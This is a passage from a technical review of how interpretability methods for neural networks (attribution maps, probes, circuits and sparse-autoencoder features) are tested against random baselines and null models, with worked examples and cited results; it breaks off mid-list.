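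The random map is the cleanest of these tests. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a central blob can correctly receive a good score for covering pixels that the model uses.

A dummy explanation can also be the wrong baseline. Three of the 14 metrics give higher scores to explanations that stay the same when the input changes slightly, and no explanation can beat the fixed blob on these. Two others give higher scores to explanations that change when the network or the explained class changes, and a map that is random every time usually does well on them. Quantus' *User guidelines*, the documentation for a toolkit of such metrics, advise people to include a random explanation as a check on the metric itself. To use this check, people need to know what score a random explanation should get.

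### How the replacement value changes the ranking

Stassin and colleagues also replaced removed pixels with black, white and two kinds of random noise, and compared the resulting rankings of the 12 methods and dummies. The patch-removal metric gave similar rankings each time, with a Kendall's tau above 0.85. Agreement was lower and varied widely for the other faithfulness metrics, with tau sometimes below 0.2 for pixel flipping. At a tau of 0.2, two replacement values rank about 40% of pairs in opposite orders.

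In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) show that even with linear models, the best-scoring attribution methods depend on how inputs are removed. They include integrated gradients and input times gradient when removal means setting an input to zero, but are plain gradients and SmoothGrad when it means adding uniform noise.

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still fail to beat a random order. If a model's output is 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, setting a to zero changes the output by 3 and setting b to zero changes it by 5, so b should rank first. Shifting each input by the same amount changes the output three times as much for a as for b, so a should rank first. Integrated gradients gives the first ranking and plain gradients give the second, and both describe the model correctly. But only two orders are possible, so whichever attribution doesn't match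 the replacement value used in the test gets the lowest possible score and can't beat any random order.

In the corrected ROAR results, Cai and colleagues replace removed pixels with the same reference value that integrated gradients uses, which may help integrated gradients beat plain gradients. They do this because an attribution is measured relative to a particular reference value, so testing it with a different one would be unfair. This is a good argument for integrated gradients as a description of what happens when pixels take the reference value, but it doesn't show that the method is more faithful in general.

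Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacement values they tested both removed information and kept the image similar to the training data. For each model, they designed a replacement image that produces almost no activity in the model's second-to-last layer, and this balanced the two goals better. They also tested the combined measure of Blücher and colleagues, which had made rankings much more consistent in the original experiments. When they included more attribution methods and replacement values, the measure no longer made rankings as consistent.

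### Keeping altered inputs familiar

ROAR retrains the model to deal with the out-of-distribution problem, which is a model's trouble with unfamiliar inputs. But if an attribution outlines a bird, removing its top pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. The retrained model can learn to recognize the hole, which makes an accurate attribution score poorly. This effect works against the advantage that Song and colleagues found for smooth regions, so an attribution's shape can raise or lower its ROAR score.

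Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid training on the attributions at all. Their method has two parts:

1. Fine-tune one copy of the model on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, up to a fixed share of the input.
2. To score an attribution, remove a random selection of its top-ranked input features, never exceeding that share, and measure the fall in accuracy. Do the same for the low-ranked features, where a good attribution should cause little change.

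The fine-tuned model was trained on inputs with about this much missing, and it could not have learned the shapes that any attribution method produces. The same model also works for every method, whereas ROAR needs new models for each.

To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues took a good attribution and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it with noise. The correct ranking of these six versions is known, and the last one is random. The table shows how well each metric recovered that ranking when it removed the top-ranked features. A score of 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. Grad-CAM, one of the two starting attributions, is a coarse heatmap computed from a late layer of the network.

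| Dataset and starting attribution | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100 with Grad-CAM, ROAR ranked the attributions almost exactly backwards, giving noisier ones better scores. F-Fidelity did best overall, though in three of the four rows, removing a random part of the top-ranked features was enough without fine-tuning.

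All four metrics recovered the correct ranking in all four image experiments when they kept the top-ranked features and removed the others. This independently supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping the top pixels. The result did not hold on sensor data from boilers, where plain removal scored only 0.22 and F-Fidelity 0.86 when the top-ranked features were kept.

On two text datasets, plain removal recovered the ranking perfectly, and Zheng and colleagues conclude that simple metrics are good enough for many language tasks. This doesn't contradict the low diagnosticity that Zhao and Aletras found, because diagnosticity concerns single predictions and Zheng and colleagues ranked averages over a whole test set.

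These experiments show that F-Fidelity can detect damage to an attribution, but not that it can rank two different methods correctly, since the correct ranking is unknown in that case. The fine-tuned model also differs slightly from the one the attribution was meant to explain.

### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Better ways of removing inputs would not make all metrics agree, because some metrics measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three attributions on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two top-ranked inputs. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the score an attribution gives each input and the actual effect of removing that input.

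| Attribution | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1st and 2nd | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2nd and 3rd | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3rd and 4th | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three attributions is the best on one criterion. The first gives the exact effect of removing each input alone, but it comes last on the other two criteria. These results have no measurement error, so a larger sample would not change them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" does not specify what should be true of the model if an attribution is right. It could mean, for example, that the attribution predicts the effect of each input, or that the top inputs are enough to support the output.

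Such reversals also occur with real models. Chan and colleagues scored four attributions for a sentence from a movie review. LIME ranked first and word omission last on the share of words needed to change the predicted class, but the two swapped places on sufficiency.

Percentiles can also differ between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In the earlier model that outputs 1 if word A or word B is present, the order that puts A first and B last beat none of the 24 possible orders on comprehensiveness. No order does better on sufficiency, because A stays in place until the last removal. A lender who reported that an explanation had beaten nearly every random alternative would also have to say which criterion was used.

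## How the choice of random comparison changes the verdict

"Better than random" has no definite meaning without a specified random baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a result looks like a discovery. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, and researchers often take a high score as a sign that the model represents whatever the probe predicts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical testing in the field, reports that probes for the sentiment of movie reviews beat guessing on every layer of BERT, but could not be distinguished on any layer from probes on copies of BERT with random weights.

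### What can be random

A random attribution replaces the explanation and leaves the trained model unchanged. Other comparisons keep the explanation method and change the labels, the activations or the model.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a score above it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | The trained model | This explanation is better than one drawn by chance |
| Probe fitted to shuffled labels | The trained model and its activations | The probe found a real pattern in the activations |
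| Rotated activations | All the information in a layer, but spread differently over its units | The individual units matter |
| One re-initialized block | Everything learned elsewhere in the network | What this block learned matters |
| Fully random weights | The architecture and the input | Training added something |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training added something |

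A probe can easily beat a baseline of shuffled labels. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) fits some probes to sentences with correct labels and others to sentences with shuffled labels. A probe succeeds if its accuracy is significantly higher than that of the shuffled probes and at least 5% higher on average, which combines a random comparison with a fixed standard. This test rules out accuracy that comes from fitting noise, but probes on a network with random weights can also pass it, because the network's activations still depend on the words in the sentence.

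*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) uses small language models to predict recorded brain responses. It calls its random-weight models "a matched reference, not a permutation null". Comparing the trained models with these shows whether training improves the predictions beyond what the architecture, tokenizer and fitted readout already provide.

A random comparison tests a claim only if it destroys the property the claim is about. Rotating a layer's activations, for example, is a demanding test of claims about single units. Bau and colleagues found detectors for far fewer concepts after rotation, so their result depended on the individual units. But rotation can't test a claim about a linear probe on the same layer, because a probe refitted to the rotated activations would score exactly as well as before. Rotating the probe's weights in the same way restores every prediction.

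Researchers also use null models to check whether an explanation changes when the learned weights are gone, or whether its score falls. An explanation may change completely and still score just as well, as can happen with SAEs trained on random networks.

### The parameter randomization test

The best-known test of whether explanations change comes from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They had noticed that some attribution maps look very much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained model. People may find such a map convincing, but it can't help them debug a model that it doesn't depend on. The test works as follows:

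1. Compute the attribution for an image with the trained network.
2. Re-initialize the weights of the output layer at random and compute the attribution again.
3. Re-initialize the next layer as well, and continue down the network until all the weights are random.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

A second version re-initializes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. A companion test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so an attribution that looks the same for it as for a network trained on the true labels does not reflect how images relate to their labels.

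Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps barely changed on any of the architectures or datasets, however much of the network was random.

For integrated gradients, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the attribution maps. After they randomized the weights in several blocks of an ImageNet network, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they took absolute values. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

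### Absolute values

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the three researchers who introduced integrated gradients, objected to an earlier version of these findings. In a short reply, *A Note about* (2018), they traced the high correlations on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

One factor was the treatment of black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. The reference input for integrated gradients was a black image, so black pixels got an attribution of zero whatever the network's weights were. These shared zeros pushed the rank correlation between any two maps close to 1.

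The other choice was to take absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still took absolute values, the correlation dropped to about 0.42 once the output layer was random, and stayed there. It fell to zero when they kept the signs. Integrated gradients multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's value, so both maps share the same pixel values. Multiplying an image by two unrelated random vectors gives a correlation of 0.424, so about 0.42 is expected if the two networks' gradients have nothing in common.

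The similarity score therefore needs its own random comparison. Autotimm's documentation requires a correlation below 0.5, a rule that integrated gradients would fail with the black pixels included and pass without them.

### The order of the layers

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from two conflicting results about guided backpropagation. The method did poorly on the randomization test, but it was better than plain gradients or integrated gradients at predicting how the model's output changed when the highest-ranked parts of ImageNet photographs were covered with blurred patches.

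Part of their explanation is that randomizing a network's weights from the output end preserves much of its behavior. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, whether their weights are learned or random. A faithful attribution therefore has to score the lake near zero both before and after randomization, which makes the two maps similar.

Large activations also tend to stay important after a neuron's weights are randomized. Suppose a neuron receives equal numbers of large and small activations, and the large ones are at least five times the size of the small ones. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, when the large activations' total contribution is positive, the small activations' total exceeds it at most about 6% of the time.

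Some architectures preserve even more when a layer is randomized. In a ResNet, skip connections carry activations past each layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the top of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. An attribution that changed completely would have been inaccurate, because the network's output had hardly changed.

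### The measure of similarity

Binder and colleagues also show that noise does well on the test. A common measure for comparing two maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which for a patch of maps A and B includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method produces independent noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the whole factor. Pure noise thus gets nearly the best score possible. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, which may be one reason why they did well in the original test.

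The choice of measure changes the verdict. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier that produces its own explanation map. After full randomization, its map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests that almost nothing had changed. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity regardless of what they highlight.

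In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), rank correlation and SSIM disagree in the opposite direction. The researchers randomized the last three feed-forward layers of an image network and recomputed the maps of SplitLRP, a variant of LRP. The rank correlation was about 1.00, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its randomization test, citing Binder and colleagues. Testing SplitLRP without SSIM would show almost no change in the maps.

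Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether an explanation responds to randomization at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, since a bigger change in the explanation may reflect more noise.

### The task

The result can also depend on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A good attribution for a trained network highlights the digit, and an attribution for a random network might too, in which case the similarity would come from the dataset.

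They designed tasks on which the two maps should differ. In one, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group. The trained network should rely only on the espresso, while a random network should favor neither photograph. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one, so both methods passed.

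These examples show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. But the original test found hardly any response on ordinary photographs, and the examples don't show otherwise, so people who use the method on such photographs still have reason to worry.

### Two revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two new versions of the model parameter randomization test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise by averaging each attribution over about 50 slightly altered copies of the input before comparing the maps. It also randomizes the network starting from the input end.

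Efficient MPRT compares the complexity of the attributions before and after randomizing the whole network:

score = (H(e_random) − H(e)) / H(e)

Here e is the attribution for the trained network and e_random is the one for the random network. H is the entropy of the attribution values after they are sorted into bins, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of values in each bin. The reasoning is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful explanation of it should be more disordered. If the entropy is 2.0 for the trained network and 2.5 for the random one, the score is 0.25.

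This avoids the problem with SSIM, since a method that outputs pure noise has about the same entropy before and after randomization and scores about zero. But the bins record only how many pixels have each value, not where they are. If randomization moved an attribution from the dog to the background without changing the mix of values, the score would be zero even though the explanation was very different.

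Under Smooth MPRT, gradient-based methods did worse than before, as expected from the argument about noise. But this amount of smoothing reduced the largest SSIM gap between methods by only about a tenth, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. Efficient MPRT had a larger effect. It ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 finding. It also ranked random attributions lower than the original test did, though in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below them.

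Hedström and colleagues measured the reliability of all three tests with the kind of summary score that Eiras-Franco and colleagues used for QGE. The best possible score is 1. Either Efficient MPRT or Smooth MPRT, the two revised tests, scored highest in each of 16 combinations of dataset, network and attribution methods, though often by a small margin. The average scores were 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original.

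All the methods they tested changed to some extent when the network became random, so all of them passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend. Sarpong and Commey treat passing as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be uninformative for the task.

### A p-value from null models

Researchers can also compare the trained model's score with scores from a null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the neuroscientists had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

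The proposed safeguard is to run the entire interpretability method on the trained model, then on B null models, and compute

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the trained model's) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the trained model as one of the draws. If it were just another null model, its score would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, apart from ties. The chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less would then be at most 5%, however many null models there are.

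Using more null models gives the test finer-grained p-values. With B = 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained model has to beat all 20 null models to get below the usual 0.05 threshold. With B = 100, the smallest is 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the trained model can get below the threshold even if four null models match or beat it.

Testing many layers brings the salmon problem back. BERT's base version has 12 layers, so a simple correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, giving 0.0042. A p-value that small requires at least 239 null models, so a hundred are not enough.

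This p-value is roughly one minus the percentile, so it also doesn't show how large the difference is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore reports effect sizes as well.

### Three probing experiments

The first experiment used 1,000 sentences from IMDB movie reviews. For each layer of BERT, the researchers averaged the activations over each sentence and trained a probe to predict whether the review was positive. They did the same for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The real BERT's probes beat guessing with large effect sizes on all layers, but their scores were not statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies on any layer. The real BERT's lead over the copies grew in the later layers, so a larger experiment might find a statistically significant difference.

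In the second experiment, probes predicted each word's part of speech in 500 sentences. BERT seemed to do very well compared with always guessing the most common tag, but its lead over 100 randomized copies was much smaller, and only its middle layers were significantly better than the copies.

The other layers can still contain information about parts of speech, according to the paper. "The" is always a determiner, and even a random network turns it into a recognizable pattern of activations from which a probe can learn the tag. Much of the information is present before training, and the comparison with random networks measures only what the trained layers add.

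The third experiment, based on work by Gurnee and Tegmark, used the small language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the 100 null models kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer, and only the later blocks were random. The comparison therefore showed what the blocks add to the embeddings.

The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, which was about 100 standard deviations above guessing. Passing the embeddings through random blocks lowered the figure to about 38% by the last layer. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, which is strong evidence that the trained blocks represent location better than random blocks do.

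The figures of 100 and 25 concern different layers, and each is measured in standard deviations of its own comparison, so the drop doesn't mean that three-quarters of the original finding was false. The figures do show that the huge margin over guessing was mostly evidence about the embeddings.

Researchers can directly estimate how much is predictable from the input, instead of using random networks to find out. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) scales a probe's score between a floor, the best prediction from a limited part of the input, and a ceiling, the best prediction from all of it. In one experiment, a network had to combine the results of several simulated studies, and a probe predicted a quantity the network needed to weight them. The probe's score fell when the kind of data changed.

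| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lead over the floor | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Scaled score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The network's lead over the floor halved, but the ceiling had also fallen, and the network still captured about four-fifths of what the data made available. The smaller lead alone would make it look as if the network had failed. The ceiling was known exactly here, but researchers have to estimate it on real data, and Garg warns that too low an estimate inflates the scaled score.

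Garg also re-examined four influential claims about what language models represent: geography, the state of an Othello board, whether a statement is true, and the demographics of their users. Some claims held up against a baseline computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained the results behind others.

### Circuits and random circuits

Researchers describe a language model as a graph whose edges carry information between its components. A circuit is a subset of those edges that is supposed to produce a particular behavior. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace what the other edges carry with zeros or with activations from a similar input that lacks the detail the behavior depends on. If the circuit then performs much like the full model, it counts as faithful.

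Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied both strict criteria and random comparisons to six known circuits. The three strict tests are:

- Equivalence: on a randomly chosen example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network is unrelated to that of the full model.
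- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a path added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits built in by hand | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object (choosing "Mary" after "John gave an apple to") | fail | fail | fail |
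| Greater-than (completing a date with a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits known to be correct pass the tests, which is some evidence that the tests work. But a circuit passes each test unless the data provide enough evidence against it, so passing is easier when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

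They then compared the four discovered circuits with random ones. To pass, a circuit had to be more faithful than 90% of random circuits, at the 5% significance level. With 100 random circuits, that means beating at least 96. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits, which had failed every strict test, passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the full model. The induction and docstring circuits passed when the random circuits were 30% of that size.

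These percentages can't be used to rank the four circuits. A large random circuit may contain every edge of the circuit being tested, in which case the two should perform about equally well. This is more likely for the induction and docstring circuits because they are relatively small.

Another test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one of the same size. All four discovered circuits passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random edges from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they drew them from the whole model. The results also depended on the values that replaced the removed activations. When these came from altered inputs, removing the entire model did less damage on two tasks than removing just the circuit, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This did not happen when they used zeros.

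Beating random circuits is weak evidence that a circuit needs all its parts. The greater-than circuit stayed about as faithful when half its edges were removed, as did the indirect-object circuit when a fifth were removed.

When every candidate circuit beats all the random ones, the comparison can't distinguish between the candidates. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits ranked at the 100th percentile against 100 random sets of edges of the same size. Faithfulness is not always a good way to choose between such circuits either. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and finds that the more faithful one can behave worse on new examples.

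Random circuits are also easy to beat because they weren't chosen by a search. A discovered circuit is the best of many candidates, and a search would return a best candidate even if the network contained nothing to find. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) accounts for this by exchanging labels within pairs of examples and repeating the whole selection procedure. A result that stands out from those repetitions is unlikely to be produced by the search alone, though the paper notes that it may still be neither minimal nor unique.

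### Perfect scores for incompatible explanations

Two contradictory explanations of a network can both score perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found many circuits that reproduced its output without error, and several ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit. They also searched the network for two different XOR algorithms, and found each in more than one place with a perfect score on the usual causal test.

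This matters to someone who wants to know which algorithm the model uses, though Méloux and colleagues say it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model has one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1, so the output always equals X. To test a circuit, one sets the nodes outside it to 0. The last column of the table gives each circuit's output when A is forced to be 1.

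| Circuit | Output | Errors | Output when A is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | X | none | 1 (correct) |
| A only | X | none | 1 (correct) |
| B only | X | none | X (wrong when X = 0) |
| Neither | 0 | whenever X = 1 | 0 (wrong) |

The first three circuits make no errors on ordinary inputs, so they meet any pass mark and get the top scaled score. A comparison with null models would also treat them alike, because it would use the same perfect score for each. Preferring the smallest circuit makes things worse, because it rules out the circuit with both nodes and leaves a tie between A and B. The two nodes are interchangeable, so nothing in the model can break the tie.

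Interventions can break the tie. Forcing A to be 1 makes the full model output 1 whatever X is, but the circuit with only B still outputs X. Forcing B to be 1 reveals the same mismatch in the circuit with only A. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full model every time, but the preference for small circuits had ruled it out.

In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Until someone finds them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that is still tied. In the example, a researcher who had tested only ordinary inputs would report that either node is enough to produce the output, and that the data don't show whether the model uses one or both.

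## Whether feature explanations beat random networks and random dictionaries

SAEs trained on random networks often get auto-interpretability scores about as high as SAEs trained on real networks. SAEs with partly random dictionaries also come close to ordinary SAEs on several metrics. But these baselines keep much of the real structure, and the gaps widen when researchers randomize more of it or measure something else.

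### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model's activations and on those of four altered versions:

- Initial: the weights that the model had before any training.
- Fully randomized: noise with the same mean and variance in place of each trained weight matrix.
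- Randomized except for embeddings: the same, but with the trained vector for each token left intact.
- Noise control: the trained network, but with a fresh random vector for a token every time it occurs.

They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe and score them. Their main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for fuzzing, which is the chance that the scoring model rates a correctly marked snippet above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5.

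For the largest Pythia model, the curves for the trained network and its three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. On explained variance and similar measures, the random networks were also closer to the trained one than to the control.

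A deliberately poor SAE also scored about as well as the others on auto-interpretability, even though it did clearly worse on explained variance and loss recovered. It had only twice as many latents as the activation vector had dimensions, and only four latents could be active at once.

### Latents that respond to one word

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, so they also measured how many different tokens activate each one. For each latent, they took the snippets that activate it most strongly and computed the entropy of its activation across tokens. The entropy is 0 bits for a latent that responds to a single token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight.

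In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. It stayed low in the random networks but was high in every layer of the noise control, so high entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction. But when Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against the fuzzing score for the largest model, only the trained network had latents that were high on both. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description tended to score.

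One latent from a randomized network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its description began "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", which misses that all three examples contain "Stark". Other latents from random networks each responded to a single word, such as "papers", "trainers" or "small". The trained network also has such latents, including one for "security" in its first layer. An average score doesn't distinguish them from latents that respond consistently to a topic across many words.

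### What a random network preserves

Random networks keep a recognizable trace of each token, as the part-of-speech probes showed, and Heap and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this may be enough for an SAE. Suppose each activation vector is a sum of a few active features plus noise, x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

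Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions and the noise have changed, but z has not, so the same few features are active as before. An SAE can find them in their new directions.

This argument doesn't hold exactly for the nonlinear steps in real networks. In toy experiments, passing word vectors through a small random network made them easier to reconstruct from a few latents, so random layers may even increase sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their main result.

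A description that says a latent responds to "small" can therefore be true even in a random network, and it would deserve a high score. The result weakens the case for treating a high average score as evidence of learned computation, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are wrong. Heap and colleagues also don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

Part of the similarity may also come from the scoring. Latents that respond to one word are the easiest to describe, so a random network full of them gets a high average score. *SAEBench* found a slightly higher average for a trained network than for a random one. It notes that its result may differ from that of Heap and colleagues partly because it used detection and they used fuzzing. But Heap and colleagues also found similar curves for trained and random networks when they used detection.

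### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Many metrics for feature explanations fail even simple checks that don't involve random networks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the three pets.

| Description | Recall: share of active images that fit it | Precision: share of fitting images that are active | IoU |
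|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a neuron responds to pets, "animal" scores as well on recall as the correct description, "pet", and "dog" scores as well on precision. Only IoU gives "pet" the single best score. Perhaps the most common test for vision models, in which people see the images that most activate a neuron and judge whether a description fits them, measures only recall.

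Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. One deletes half of a correct concept's labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The other adds labels where the concept is absent, as if it were too broad. A good metric should give a lower score both times. Five of 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when it used only top-activating and random excerpts, which is how OpenAI computed its simulation scores. That fits the audit by Huang and colleagues, who found many errors in descriptions that had scored above 0.8.

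AUROC also failed. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 1,000 images, and those 10 are the only ones that show pets. With the correct labels, AUROC is 1. Deleting half the pet labels adds five active images to the 990 inactive ones labeled as non-pets. AUROC then falls only to 0.997, while IoU falls to 0.5.

*CoSy* (2024) is vulnerable to this problem. It generates images that fit a description and compares the neuron's response to them with its response to random natural images. Both of its scores, AUROC and the difference in average activation, are among the metrics that failed. If a neuron responds to all pets, generated pictures of dogs will activate it far more than random photographs do, so "dog" can score about as well as "pet". Comparing against random images can show that a description is related to the neuron, but not that it is complete. *LINE* (2026), which describes neurons in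 vision models, still uses this benchmark.

Detection tests on latents have the opposite weakness if half of the snippets are active and half are random inactive ones. Suppose a latent is active in one snippet in 1,000, and its description fits all of those snippets plus an equal number of inactive ones. The inactive half of the test will rarely contain a snippet that fits the description, so the accuracy stays close to 1. A description that fits only half of the active snippets gets 0.75. Overly broad descriptions of rare latents can therefore score almost as well as accurate ones.

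### Comparisons that favor trained networks

Other experiments do find differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that auto-interpretability scores were clearly higher for a trained one-layer language model than for a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest model, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because a rare word often carries a specific meaning, so a network that only passes words along still preserves some conceptual information. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare.

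*SAEBench* compared SAEs on the trained and initial versions of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. The SAEs on the trained version did much better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to predict a concept such as a person's profession. On the initial version, SAE latents did about as well as, or worse than, the network's raw activations.

Probes on the raw activations, with no SAE involved, reached 94% accuracy for the trained network and 84% for the random one. The 10-point difference shows how much training adds to what a random network already preserves.

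*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for interpretable features in the dimensions of language models, without an SAE. Its average scores differed considerably, on a scale where chance is 0.5.

| Model | Trained | Random | Random features scoring at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

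The paper attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between token embeddings that survive random layers. It suggests the effect is stronger in Mistral because of its smaller vocabulary. The fixed threshold of 0.75 therefore filters out random features in two models but lets some through in the third. Each model had only one random copy, so another draw could change the exact numbers.

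Researchers can also retrain the SAE from a different random starting point and check which latents recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high detection scores for SAEs on both a trained and a random GPT-2, but the latents from the random network did not recur. Recurrence is a demanding test even for trained networks, since earlier work that Chanin cites found only about 30% of latents in both of two runs of the same SAE.

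### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder vectors stay at random values, and only the encoder learns.
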